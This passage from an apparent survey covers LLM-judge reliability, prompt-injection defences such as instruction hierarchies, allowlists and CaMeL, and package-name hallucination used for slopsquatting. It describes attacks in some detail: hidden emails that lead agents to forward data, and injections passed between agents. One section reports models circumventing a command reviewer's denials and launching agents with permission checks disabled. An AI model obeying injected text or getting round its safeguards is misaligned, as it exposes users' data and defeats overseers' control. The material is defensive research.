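The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the estimation errors of small models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than those of models from different families.

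A different design does not guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares three language models with a version of Jev, the model in Demir's experiment that returns a probability for each option. On 92 health questions where Jev gave a wrong verdict, the language models repeated its error 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected by chance. Averaging several runs of one judge removes only random variation. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) shows that the judge's systematic errors remain.

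Hossain and colleagues had more success with mixing strong and weak judges. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. These are their results on the same 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
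| 6 leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel was the most independent, but the three strongest models were more accurate. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed panel scored highest, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three strongest models. Independence therefore helps only if the extra judges are accurate enough.

### How well judges agree with people

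A judge that is given the correct answer mostly has to check whether a response matches it. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers to three types of factual question. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a judge used written criteria to grade answers about the EU's AI Act, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled verdicts. That sample is small, however. If the reviewer disagreed with 5% of all verdicts, a sample of 50 would still show no disagreements about 8% of the time.

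Model judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed 88.3% of the time. The judge accepted only 3% of the answers the raters marked wrong but rejected 15% of those they marked right, some of them because they lacked detail.

Agreement was much lower in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. The judge, GPT-5.4, was given the passages the chatbot had retrieved. Its agreement with human raters on correctness had a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It also gave higher correctness scores, averaging 1.44 out of 2 where people averaged 1.24. On whether the answers followed from the passages, the averages were almost identical (1.67 and 1.63) but kappa was still only 0.40, so comparing averages alone would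 have hidden how often individual verdicts differed.

Experts disagree with each other, so a judge can't realistically be expected to agree with them perfectly. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judges' agreement with the combined labels of five experts (a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84) was within the range for pairs of experts.

### Training compared with guidance at answer time

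A second model can also steer an answer while the first model is writing it. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of guidance with training. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for maths problems and Python tutoring, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for general questions.

For training, the researchers used DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, with a shared network and a separate output layer for each objective. For guidance, they left the original model's weights unchanged and had it propose five versions of the next step. A scoring model rated them, and the system kept the highest-rated one and continued from there. To train the main maths scorer, the researchers had the model finish each partial solution five times, compared the final answers with the answer key, and combined the results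 with an existing scorer's ratings of each step. The scorer for engaging explanations learned from a judge's verdicts. On 200 human-labelled solutions, this judge was right 75.8% of the time.

The table shows scores before and after each method. It uses the best result from multi-objective training and the scorer meant for each objective. The starting scores differ slightly because guidance makes the model write in separate steps.

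| Objective | Training | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in maths | 0.711 → 0.735 | 0.685 → 0.799 |
| Engaging maths explanations | 0.501 → 0.884 | 0.513 → 0.719 |
| Engaging tutoring | 0.322 → 0.451 | 0.338 → 0.466 |
| Helpfulness | 0.580 → 0.639 | 0.575 → 0.671 |
| Honesty | 0.304 → 0.369 | 0.304 → 0.469 |
| Truthfulness | 0.189 → 0.248 | 0.190 → 0.330 |

Guidance raised maths accuracy by about 11 points, while training raised it by about 2. Using both gave an accuracy of 0.800, so adding training to guidance made almost no difference. Shen and colleagues conclude that guidance works best where correctness is verifiable, and that training already provides much of the benefit for subjective objectives.

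The evidence for the second part is weaker. Guidance improved helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness scores more than training did, but trained reward models both guided the system and scored it, so the system may partly have learned to produce what those models score highly. The two methods did about equally well on engaging tutoring. Training was clearly ahead only on engaging maths explanations, and that lead depended on the prompt. Guidance reached 0.903 when the prompt also asked for intuitive explanations and relatable examples.

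The size of that lead also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, training raised the share of engaging explanations by 12.6 points and guidance raised it by 8.7. Three people also labelled answers to 100 problems. By their majority vote, training raised the engaging share from 64% to 87%, a smaller gain than the rise from 46% to 85% under the original judge.

Guidance still worked well with random errors in the scoring. When the researchers ignored the scorer's ranking half the time and picked a candidate at random, maths accuracy fell only from 0.799 to 0.750. Errors that the scorer shares with the model could do more damage, because the scorer would favour the same wrong step every time.

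### Giving the judge evidence

A judge model that sees only an answer often cannot detect that the answer is wrong. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. In each of three runs, a judge that saw only this reply found no error. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

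Three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items caught and the share of good items accepted, and chance is 0.5. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, but the cheapest judge with the source was more accurate than the most expensive one without it. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text.

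A reference answer can replace the source when a question has only one right answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with human annotators better when given good references than GPT-4o did when given synthetic ones. For news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference alongside the source removed 82% of the precision gained from the source.

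Feedback from a judge that lacks the evidence can be worse than no feedback. In one experiment, a model's answers met 84% of the user's stated requirements. After the model revised them on the advice of a judge that had not seen the requirements, they met 70%. They met 87% when the model was told to revise without any feedback, and 90% when a program listed the requirements the answers had missed. Like an error message from a test suite, the program's list bases the revision on an external check.

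### Breaking answers into claims

HalluHard's judge and the fact-checking rewards used in training both split answers into separate claims. A single claim is easier to match with a passage, and a verdict on each claim shows where any errors are.

Kumar and colleagues matched each claim with its evidence and used a small entailment model to compare the two. On answers that drew on a source text, their method found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. Since the method changed both the kind of model and the way it split the text, the comparison does not show how much splitting alone helped. The method failed on summaries that paraphrased their source, with a balanced accuracy of 0.522.

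Splitting an answer into claims also gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, and these errors are independent, an answer with ten correct claims has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Removing only the rejected claims is therefore usually better than rejecting the whole answer.

### Calibrating on human labels

A sample of human verdicts shows how often a judge accepts right answers (t) and wrong ones (f). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these two rates when it estimates a model's accuracy. In the simplest case, if the judge accepts a share A of all answers, the share that is really right is:

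p = (A − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of answers, including 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then p, the share of answers that are right, is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%. This corrects the estimate of p, but about 14% of the accepted answers are still wrong, and the correction does not identify them.

The two rates also depend on which model's answers the judge is grading. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge separately, since a judge is more lenient towards models that share its mistakes. A new sample is also needed when users start asking different questions. Hossain and colleagues suggest using trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and to find the errors that several judges share.

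People should label the sample before they see the judge's verdicts. The University of New Hampshire paper *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Labels collected that way would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Calibrating a judge cannot eliminate most of the human labelling needed to evaluate the newest models. According to Kohli, Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

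## Allowlists and trained resistance to hostile instructions

The errors that judges and classifiers miss are mostly accidents, but in a prompt injection attack someone causes the error on purpose. The attacker puts an instruction in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads it while working for someone else may obey. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. The user asks only for an inbox summary, but if the attack works, the agent also forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing who uses an agent.

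These attacks are possible because a language model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label where each part came from, but they also have to train the model to act on those labels.

The damage a hostile instruction can do depends on what the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the agent in its Atlas web browser is a higher-value target because it can click and type as the user would. The software developer Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when a system has private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Willison (2026) welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts the system's ability to send information out.

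Training can make an agent less likely to obey a hostile instruction, and an external check can limit what happens if the agent obeys anyway. Both defend against the same adversary, so their strengths are easier to compare here than in most other cases.

### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the language models of its time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different levels of access, and the paper proposed similarly training models to follow the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this first version had three levels of privilege, which researchers taught to GPT-3.5 with synthetic conflicts, supervised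 fine-tuning and RLHF. The newer paper's method has five levels and penalises violations more heavily near the top, such as when a tool's output overrides the platform's safety rules.

*SecAlign* (2024) used preference training instead. Each example consists of an input with an injected instruction, a response to the user's instruction and a response to the injected one. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a restaurant review, and someone has added "Write a poem about the sea" to the review. The model is trained to prefer the summary to the poem, much as DPO trains a model to prefer factual responses. This needs no human raters, because the response to the user's instruction is always the better one. The researchers tested five models against six kinds of attack and later used an improved version of the method to build an open model with 70 billion weights.

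Training a model to resist hostile instructions doesn't have to make it less useful. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tool use in which some of the data agents read contains injected instructions. Attacks succeeded 4.24% of the time before training, 0.91% after supervised fine-tuning and never after a further round of DPO. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 25% to 32%, then fell to 28%. Because the model still failed most user tasks, some attacks may have failed only because it couldn't carry them out.

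Other defences change the prompt, for instance by marking untrusted text or repeating the user's task after that text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these defences generally rely on learned behaviour too and give no hard guarantee.

### Rates from the September 2026 system cards

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for successful injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%.

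The security company Gray Swan runs an outside benchmark built from attacks that people submitted in public competitions. It covers coding, tool use and controlling a computer through its screen. These are the chances that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
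| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

Anthropic switched off its protections against prompt injection for its tests but kept the classifiers that block dangerous requests, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. The sets of attacks also differed slightly (1,804 and 1,810). For Fable 5.1, nearly all the risk came from screen control, where the rate over 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools.

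Scores like these go out of date when the attacks change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 over 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. Gray Swan then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, among other changes, and Opus 5's rate more than doubled.

Adaptive testing has shown that learned defences which resist nearly every known attack can still fail often against an attacker who adjusts to them. Anthropic measures this with Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through reinforcement learning and search. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios with newer models. A second version trained for longer. These are the results for Fable 5.1, with and without probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for injected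 instructions before the model acts on them:

| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Original | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Real attackers would usually do worse, because they don't know the exact task in advance and repeated attempts may expose them. Even so, the same model had a rate of 1.0% over 15 attempts on the fixed benchmark.

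Most of the failures in this test came from how two safeguards interacted. When a classifier flags a request as possible misuse for hacking, it sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Against the stronger attacker, the classifier redirected about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came from one of those. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That doesn't prove Fable would have resisted the others, because the classifier may have redirected the most dangerous ones.

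### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, a developer would have to reduce q to about 0.01%. In OpenAI's internal test, the improvement cut failures from 3.77% to 0.21% per query. Over 100 independent attempts, that would reduce the chance of at least one failure from 98% to 19%.

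Attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The right-hand column below comes from a simple alternative model in which 63% of scenarios are vulnerable and the rest always resist. Each attempt on a vulnerable scenario has a 7.5% chance of success.

| Attempts | Measured | If all attempts were independent | If 63% of scenarios were vulnerable |
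|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The alternative fits much better, though other explanations could fit as well. If it is roughly right, many situations are safe no matter how often the attacker tries, while others are almost certain to fail eventually. An average success rate per attempt hides this difference. The Shade results show the same pattern. With the original attacker and no probes, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would have broken every scenario, but nine of the 40 held.

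Copies of an agent also share the same weights, so a hostile email that works on one copy will probably work on many others with similar instructions. Attacks on a thousand inboxes will therefore tend to succeed or fail together.

The risk depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards on, it still reached 57.1%. By September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only 2 of the 14 screen-control scenarios, each of which Shade attacked 200 times.

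### Lists enforced by ordinary code

An allowlist contains the tools, commands, recipients or web addresses that an agent may use. It works because the model doesn't carry out its own actions. To send an email, the model writes a structured request with a recipient and a text, and an ordinary program does the sending. Before it does, the program can run a few simple steps:

1. Read the name of the tool, and stop if the list does not include it.
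2. Read the details that the rule covers, such as the recipient's address, and put them in a standard form.
3. Compare them with the permitted values, and stop if none match.
4. Carry out the request.

The program's decision doesn't depend on the hostile email or the model's reasoning. Even an attacker who gets the model to comply fully will fail, provided that the model can't edit the list or reach the tool another way.

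An allowlist blocks everything that isn't on it, an approach called default denial. A blocklist does the opposite and permits everything except known dangers. If an attacker registers a new web address, a blocklist lets the agent visit it until someone notices, while an allowlist blocks it immediately.

The same rule refuses a new customer's email address, or a software tool that the user needs for the first time. When conditions change, default denial mostly produces extra refusals, which users notice, while a trained model may fail without anyone noticing. A fixed list suits an agent with a narrow job, such as one that files invoices in a single accounting system. It suits a general browsing agent badly, because nobody can list in advance every page that a user might want. (Curated package lists face a similar trade-off.)

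### CaMeL: planning before reading

A plain allowlist permits a listed action whether the user or an attacker chose it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by recording where information came from. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans without seeing untrusted text and another reads that text but cannot act.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague, Priya, the delivery date from a supplier's latest email. The email also contains a hidden instruction to send the company's price list to an outside address. CaMeL handles the task in four steps:

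1. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends it to Priya.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It stores the email under a name without showing it to the planning model, and records where it came from and who may see it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date. The interpreter records that this date came from the email.
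4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, using the recipient and the recorded origin of each piece of data.

The price list stays where it is because no step of the plan opens it. The hidden instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but can't add new ones. For example, if the user had also asked the agent to alert a manager about late deliveries, a false date in the email could trigger that alert.

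The policy is necessary because a legitimate plan can still use bad data. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the supplier's email, whoever wrote the email chooses the recipient. The plan is what the user asked for, so control-flow integrity doesn't help. The policy can block the message if the report is private and the recipient has no right to read it.

CaMeL requires no change to either model's weights, but it still relies on their learned behaviour to write the plan and read the email. The external parts are the interpreter and the policies, which people have to write. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that using Python, even in a restricted form, makes it hard to establish strong guarantees about the flow of information, and suggests a language that builds the labels into its types.

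### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to systems in which several agents work together, and tested five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately. The researchers had switched off the policies in step 4, so separating the planning from the reading was enough to stop nearly all of these attacks.

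Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of other systems. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, adapted CaMeL's released code to run on the full benchmark and found a much larger reduction. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 of the 97, though a small share of attacks succeeded. Under attack, it completed 356 of 629 tasks, compared with 195 for CaMeL.

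The comparison has no undefended system, so it doesn't show how many of CaMeL's failures were due to the defence. The adaptation could also have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. But the defence plausibly caused some of the failures, because CaMeL's planner has to anticipate what it will need, whereas an ordinary agent, like SecureClaw's, can look at each result before deciding what to do next. A request such as "do the tasks that my manager lists in this email" is particularly difficult, since the user wants the agent to follow instructions from the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the performance loss from their own version tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones.

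### Several agents together

Companies increasingly split work among agents, with one coordinating the others. Each agent treats the message that calls it as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can defeat CaMeL even when every agent runs it.

In their experiment, a coordinating agent had one agent retrieve information about job applicants from a database, then had another send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hostile instruction. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data, and it did not change their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the last agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request. That agent added a step that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

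Each agent had kept its own guarantee, but the system failed because the message between them carried the text without the record of its origin. Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that any system of two or more agents that receives untrusted data has the same weakness if the agents can run any of their tools on request and pass on the results.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two channels. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the trusted instruction, while untrusted values travel separately with their labels attached. This reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to 0.0%. The difference looks small because few attacks in the benchmark got through this gap, but an adaptive adversary would target it.

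### Checking links before opening them

An agent can leak information just by opening a link, because a web address can contain data and the website that receives the request can record it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an external check against such leaks.

OpenAI first considered a list of trusted websites and found it insufficient. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. A strict list would also warn users about harmless sites so often that they would learn to click through the warnings.

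The company's check instead looks up the exact address in an index of public web addresses, collected by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise, the system prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. An address that an attacker has just constructed to contain a user's private data is very unlikely to be in the index.

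The check therefore does not require anyone to decide which websites are reputable. It is meant only to stop the agent from quietly leaking data through the web address. OpenAI states that the check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. A new page or a private link to a shared document may be harmless but missing from the index.

A related mechanism, Safe Url, detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. OpenAI uses Safe Url for navigation and bookmarks in Atlas and for searches and navigation in its Deep Research tool.

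Anthropic's auto mode, the default in its coding tool Claude Code, relies more on learned checks. It combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic tested it in 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test does not show how well auto mode would resist an attacker who had adapted to it.

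### How lists fail

Suppose an agent obeys 1% of injected instructions, and a list permits 5% of the actions that attackers ask for. As in the formula for residual error, the rates multiply, so the chance of harm is 1% × 5% = 0.05% per attempt, or about 5% over 100 attempts. But an adaptive adversary can get around the list by asking only for permitted actions. If even one of these is harmful enough, the chance over 100 attempts returns to 63%, the same as without the list. A list therefore protects well against an adversary only if none of the actions it permits can do serious harm.

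An allowlist offers less protection when its entries are broad. Permission to visit a whole website includes every page on it, and permission to run a programming language includes nearly anything a program can do. Narrower entries help, but a permitted service can still be used for a forbidden purpose. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a system that allows outgoing email, where an injected instruction can send sensitive data out in a plausible message. An allowlist of tools would let the message through because the email tool is permitted. CaMeL's policies can catch it because they also check where the contents came from.

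Allowlist entries also become outdated. A former contractor's address may stay on the list of approved recipients for years, and a web address can pass to a new owner, but the code will still allow both. Someone has to review the entries and protect the list from tampering.

Many systems ask the user to approve any request that isn't on the allowlist, but the user may be busy. If one request in 1,000 is hostile and the list covers 95% of legitimate ones, the user will see about 51 questions per 1,000 requests, 50 of them false alarms. A user who has learned to approve nine in ten without reading them has about a 90% chance of approving the hostile one. Showing exactly what data would leave, as Safe Url does, gives the user a better reason to stop, but reducing the number of questions probably matters more.

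The agent itself may try to get round a refusal. In tests with no attacker, OpenAI measured how models react when Auto-review, a second model that checks commands in its coding tool, denies a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured set-up. GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Anthropic found very rare cases in internal use where Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. Training a model to accept refusals makes gaps in an allowlist less dangerous, and enforcing the allowlist outside the model's control limits the damage when that training fails.

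Finally, an attacker can do harm through text alone. Lockdown Mode limits the network requests that could send data to an attacker, but OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes, warns that an injection could still affect the accuracy of a response. Someone who hides an instruction in a product review might want only a more favourable summary. The agent then takes no action that an allowlist could block, and the user gets bad advice, much as when someone tampers with an indexed document. CaMeL has the same limit. If the supplier's email causes the quarantined model to return the wrong delivery date, the plan will pass every check and send that date to Priya.

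## Invented software packages: one fault treated by every method

Most software depends on packages, ready-made pieces of code that people publish on a registry for others to install. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. A single lookup in the registry shows whether a name is registered, and few other hallucinations are as easy to detect. Researchers have therefore tried nearly every kind of fix and check on this fault.

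### How a wrong name becomes an attack

An invented package name does little harm until someone registers it, because the command to install it fails with an error. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask popular models for code, note which nonexistent packages they recommend, and publish malware under those names. The malware can run as soon as someone installs the package.

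Security researchers call this slopsquatting. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word to an April 2025 conversation about registries' logs of failed lookups, which list the missing packages people try to install. An attacker who saw these logs would know which names are most valuable.

The attack is worthwhile only if a model makes the same mistake for many people. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Restricting the models to their most likely tokens slightly raised the rate of invented names. The wrong name is apparently often the model's most likely output rather than a result of random sampling.

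### How often models invent packages

Later work uses the same study as its baseline. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the names of the packages each sample needed against full lists from PyPI and npm. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, while the open models invented 21.7%. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names.

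In April 2026, Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Their rates of invented packages ranged from 3.63% for Haiku to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek's rate, 4.80%, was within the commercial models' range. The lowest rate was almost the same as in the earlier study, where GPT-4 Turbo's was 3.59%. The test does not cover the stronger models released since April.

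These figures come from version 4 of Churilov's paper (November 2026), which corrects earlier versions. The earlier versions used saved package lists from 2025, which lacked packages registered later. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have different names on the registry and in code. Programmers install scikit-learn, for example, but import it as sklearn. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Churilov did not correct the older study in the same way, so the comparison may favour the newer models.

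Python's standard library also causes false alarms, because it comes with the language and is not on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that counting standard modules such as `math` as inventions raised the measured rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov found no such names among the ones to be checked. Two studies can therefore get different results because they use different lists, even though the ground truth looks simple.

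The rate also depends on the programming language. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that the foundational studies focused on mainstream languages such as Python and JavaScript, and measures the rate for Rust too. Djire and colleagues tested eight small open models in four languages. On average, the models invented 22% of the packages they named for Python, 23% for JavaScript, 35% for Ruby and 38% for Rust.

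The five models Churilov tested all invented the same 104 package names, 54 of which differ by a single character from a registered package. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of several companies' models. Some of the 104 can't be registered by an attacker, including four under an npm prefix owned by an organisation. After Churilov disclosed an earlier, longer list, PyPI's security team reported that its rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration.

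### The remedies side by side

The table below gives the share of named packages that did not exist, before and after each remedy. The figures for fine-tuning and for PackMonitor, which masks unlisted package names as the model writes, come from Liu and colleagues. The unlearning figures come from *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026), and the editing figures from *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The retrieval figures are averages from Djire and colleagues.

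| Remedy | Model | Before | After | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 16.14% | 2.66% | 72.6% → 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning | CodeLlama-7B | 26.28% | 10.27% | 18.3% → 4.3% |
| Adaptive unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 21.23% | 2.56% | 66.98% → 68.57% |
| Adaptive unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.4% → 73.17% |
| Model editing | Average of three models | 44.2% | 15.3% | −1.4 to +0.6 points |
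| Retrieval | Average of eight small models | 29.7% | 18.1% | – |
| PackMonitor | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 16.14% | 0% | Unchanged |
| PackMonitor | CodeLlama-7B | 26.28% | 0% | Unchanged |

The test sets differ, so most rows can't be compared. Only the fine-tuning and PackMonitor rows share both models and prompts. The unlearning study picked prompts that produced many invented names, and the editing study kept only prompts on which a model invented a package in more than half of its answers. Both studies' starting rates are therefore far above the roughly 4% that Churilov measured. The coding scores are from HumanEval, except for unlearning, where they are averages of four tests. None of these models is close to the current frontier.

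### Three ways to change the weights

Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples without invented packages. The models then invented packages much less often, but DeepSeek-Coder lost more than a third of its HumanEval score and CodeLlama lost about three quarters. When the PackMonitor team tried the fine-tuned models on a second benchmark, the models often did not follow the required output format, so the team could not score them there.

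Adaptive unlearning tries to avoid this damage by treating each token according to what it is part of. It repeats a cycle:

1. The model answers coding prompts and lists the packages that its code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented names less likely, and keeps all the other tokens close to the original model's behaviour.
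4. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the cycle goes on.

Both parts of the third step matter. On the smaller model, rewarding real package names alone left the rate at 12.1%, and suppressing invented ones alone left it at 12.4%. Doing both lowered it to 2.56%.

There is little evidence that this carries over to new tasks. The researchers trained the models on 20 prompts and tested them on 40 new ones, but those 40 were rewordings of the same 20 tasks. The models had clearly learned more than the exact wording, though it is still unknown whether they would do as well on an unfamiliar programming task.

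The side effects were also mixed. The smaller model's average coding score rose slightly, while the larger model's fell by 4.2 points, with its HumanEval score dropping from 81.1% to 73.2%. The smaller model's KL divergence from the original was 1.42 for questions about packages and 0.08 for ordinary code, as intended. It was 0.99 for general instructions, so the change was less contained than the paper's term "surgical" suggests.

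Model editing changes far less of the network. The method, called BOUND, first finds the five weight matrices that most affect whether the model is more likely to output invented package names than real ones. It then uses 50 prompts to train small additions to those matrices, leaving the original weights unchanged. This takes under two minutes on average and produces a file of about 731 kilobytes.

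BOUND was trained on requests to recommend packages, and its effect shrank as the task moved away from that. These are averages for the three models:

| Task | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, prompts used for editing | 44.6% | 9.0% | 79.9% |
| Recommending packages, new prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65.4% |
| Writing install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
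| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 12.8% |

Here, distribution shift occurs within a single narrow fault. A developer who tested only recommendations would think the edit had removed most of the problem, although generated code still had nearly as many invented packages as before.

A low rate of invented packages can also mean that a model has stopped naming packages. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on the same examples and asked it for install commands, it named no packages, real or invented. The models that learned to refuse every trivia question failed in much the same way. BOUND has a training term that rewards real names, and without that term Qwen3 stopped recommending real packages.

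### Retrieval and second looks

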